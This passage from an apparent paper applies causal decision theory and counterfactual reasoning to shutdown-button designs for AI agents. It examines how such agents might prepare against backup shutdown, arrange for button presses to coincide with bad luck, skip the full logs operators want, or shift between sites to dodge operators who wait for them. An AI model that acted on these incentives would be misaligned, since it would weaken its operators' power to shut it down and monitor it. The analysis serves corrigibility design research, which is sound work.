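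- Had you taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take two, and you would have nothing.

The first remark backtracks from the choice to an earlier prediction. The second holds fixed everything the choice does not influence, which is the reading causal decision theorists need.

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's formula does not always favour taking both boxes. On a common account of counterfactuals, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. If the predictor is right in every world much like ours, then it is right in the nearest world where you take one box, and that box holds the million. The formula then favours taking one box. Gallow answers that causal decision theorists do not have to accept the most natural reading of a counterfactual.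 Some stipulate that their counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence.

The same ambiguity affects "had nobody pressed the button". If operators reliably stop failing projects, the most similar world in which nobody pressed the button might be one where the project was succeeding. A designer who doesn't specify which kind of counterfactual they want may get the conditional answer.

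Lewis's own theory of counterfactuals was meant to avoid backtracking in ordinary cases. In his account, the relevant world has the same past as ours until shortly before the supposed event. Then a "small miracle", a minor local breach of our laws of nature, brings the event about, and afterwards the laws hold as usual. For an unpressed button, the miracle might be a spring that jams under the operator's finger. An intervention on the button plays the same role in a causal model. The operators still want to press the button, which is why Taylor's agent prepares for a backup shutdown.

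A backtracking supposition changes the past and leaves every mechanism intact. In a causal model, this means keeping every equation and altering the background conditions so that the button stays up. In the resulting world, nobody is prevented from pressing it, because nobody wanted to. But when people don't want to press the button, it is usually because things are going well, so the agent can gain by arranging for the press to coincide with bad luck.

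Backtracking also leaves open which part of the past should change. In the first section's example, half of all projects fail, and the operators try to press the button only when a project is failing, but they misjudge one run in ten. Of every ten runs in which they press the button, nine are failures they judged correctly and one is a success they misjudged. The table shows three ways to imagine those runs without a press.

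| What gives way | Average U_N | What the agent imagines in most runs | Resulting fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button's mechanism | 1 | The project fails, and people push a button that stays up | It prepares against a backup shutdown and bets on a broken button |
| The operators' judgement | 1 | The project fails, and people think it is going well | It plans for people who do not recognise a failure |
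| The project's success | 9 | The project succeeds, and nobody wants to press | It gains from presses that follow bad luck |

The first row is an intervention, and the other two are backtracking counterfactuals. Changing the project's success gives a bonus of 9, the same as conditioning on no press. Conditioning lets both background conditions vary, rather than choosing one to change, and weights the results by their probabilities. Here, given that the button is unpressed, success is nine times as likely as an overlooked failure.

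There may not always be a fact about what would have followed from an action, and Gallow notes that Gibbard and Harper's formula goes wrong when there isn't. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is neither true that you would win nor true that you would lose, both counterfactuals have zero probability and the formula scores the bet 0, even though you would lose money either way. Lewis avoided this by asking only what the chances would have been. The philosopher James Joyce doubted that even the chances are always settled, giving the example of how likely it is that a child you never had would have become a dentist.

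Compensation for shutdown needs only an expected value, so the problem with the $100 bet does not apply, but Joyce's doubt still does. If the agent is shut down on the first day of a twenty-year project, the bonus depends on what the agent's model predicts for those twenty years, and there may be no correct figure to compare that prediction with.

### A button that always works

Another objection to causal decision theory comes from determinism. If the laws of nature and the distant past together determine what you do, you could have acted differently only if the laws or the past had been different. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga turned this into a dilemma, which Fusco sets out as two bets.

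The agent is confident in a deterministic theory of physics, D. In the first bet, it wins a prize if it raises its hand and D is true, or if it keeps its hand down and D is false, so it should raise its hand. The second bet is a form of Newcomb's problem. The agent receives a million if the distant past was one that, under D, leads to a raised hand, and a further thousand if it keeps its hand down. An agent that follows causal decision theory keeps its hand down, because nothing it does can affect the past.

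Elga proved that no single way of supposing the two actions supports both choices if it gives zero probability to combinations that D rules out. If D is true and the past leads to a raised hand, the hand cannot stay down. To suppose that it stays down, the agent must give up either D or that past. Giving up D undermines the choice in the first bet, and giving up the past undermines the choice in the second.

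The dilemma also applies to shutdown, even if physics is not deterministic, because it requires only a reliable button. Suppose the rule is that a pushed button always goes down, and the relevant past is that somebody pushed it. The button can stay up only if one of these is false. Under Taylor's intervention, the agent keeps the push and gives up the rule, so it buys a ticket that pays only if a pushed button stays up. Under conditioning, the agent keeps the rule and gives up the push, so it treats an unpressed button as evidence of whatever would have kept people from pushing it. Designers can choose which of these mistakes the agent makes, but they can't keep both the actual rule and the actual past.

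Fusco replies that Elga's proof evaluates both bets with the same initial probabilities. Learning what prizes are on offer can change how likely an agent thinks it is to perform each action, and therefore what it believes about anything correlated with those actions. The two bets may then have to be evaluated with different probabilities, in which case the proof fails. This reply is hard to apply to Taylor's agent. The agent's objective fixes the weight of each branch regardless of how likely a press is, so no change in that probability will stop the agent from buying the ticket.

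Gallow rejects the causal readings of both "the past would have been different" and "the laws would have been broken". Causal counterfactuals by definition hold fixed whatever a choice doesn't influence, and a choice influences neither the past nor the laws. A designer can make a similar stipulation by writing do(not-Press). This makes the supposition well defined, but the agent still plans for a button that doesn't respond when people push it.

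### An overseer who predicts the agent

How the agent supposed its own action did not matter in the coin example, but it would matter if the operators acted on a prediction of that action, perhaps after testing a copy of the agent.

Suppose the operators want the agent to keep full logs, which would reduce U_N by 1. Before the agent starts, they predict with 99 per cent accuracy whether it will keep them, and give it resources worth 100 units if they expect logs and 10 units if they do not. An agent that conditions on its own action values keeping logs at 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 − 1 = 98.1 and skipping them at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9, so it keeps them. An agent that intervenes on its own action treats the resources as already settled, so it skips the logs to save 1 unit.

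Intervening on the button does not determine which of these two agents the designers get, because the prediction affects U_N through the resources. The designers must therefore specify two suppositions, one for the action and one for the press. The "causal utility mixing" formula uses do(·) for both, which gives an agent that skips the logs. An agent that conditions on its action but intervenes on the button would keep the logs and still would not build the arm.

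If the prediction matters only because it affects the button, intervention makes the prediction irrelevant. In Gibbard and Harper's best-known case of this kind of instability, a traveller must go to either Aleppo or Damascus, knowing that Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted the traveller would choose. As soon as a causal decision theorist expects to go to one city, the other looks better.

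Operators could create the same situation by predicting which of two sites the agent will use, waiting there, and pressing the button if the agent arrives. A causal decision theorist that only wanted to keep running would have reason to change its mind each time it settled on a site. Taylor's agent would not, because the button is unpressed at both sites in one branch and pressed at both in the other.
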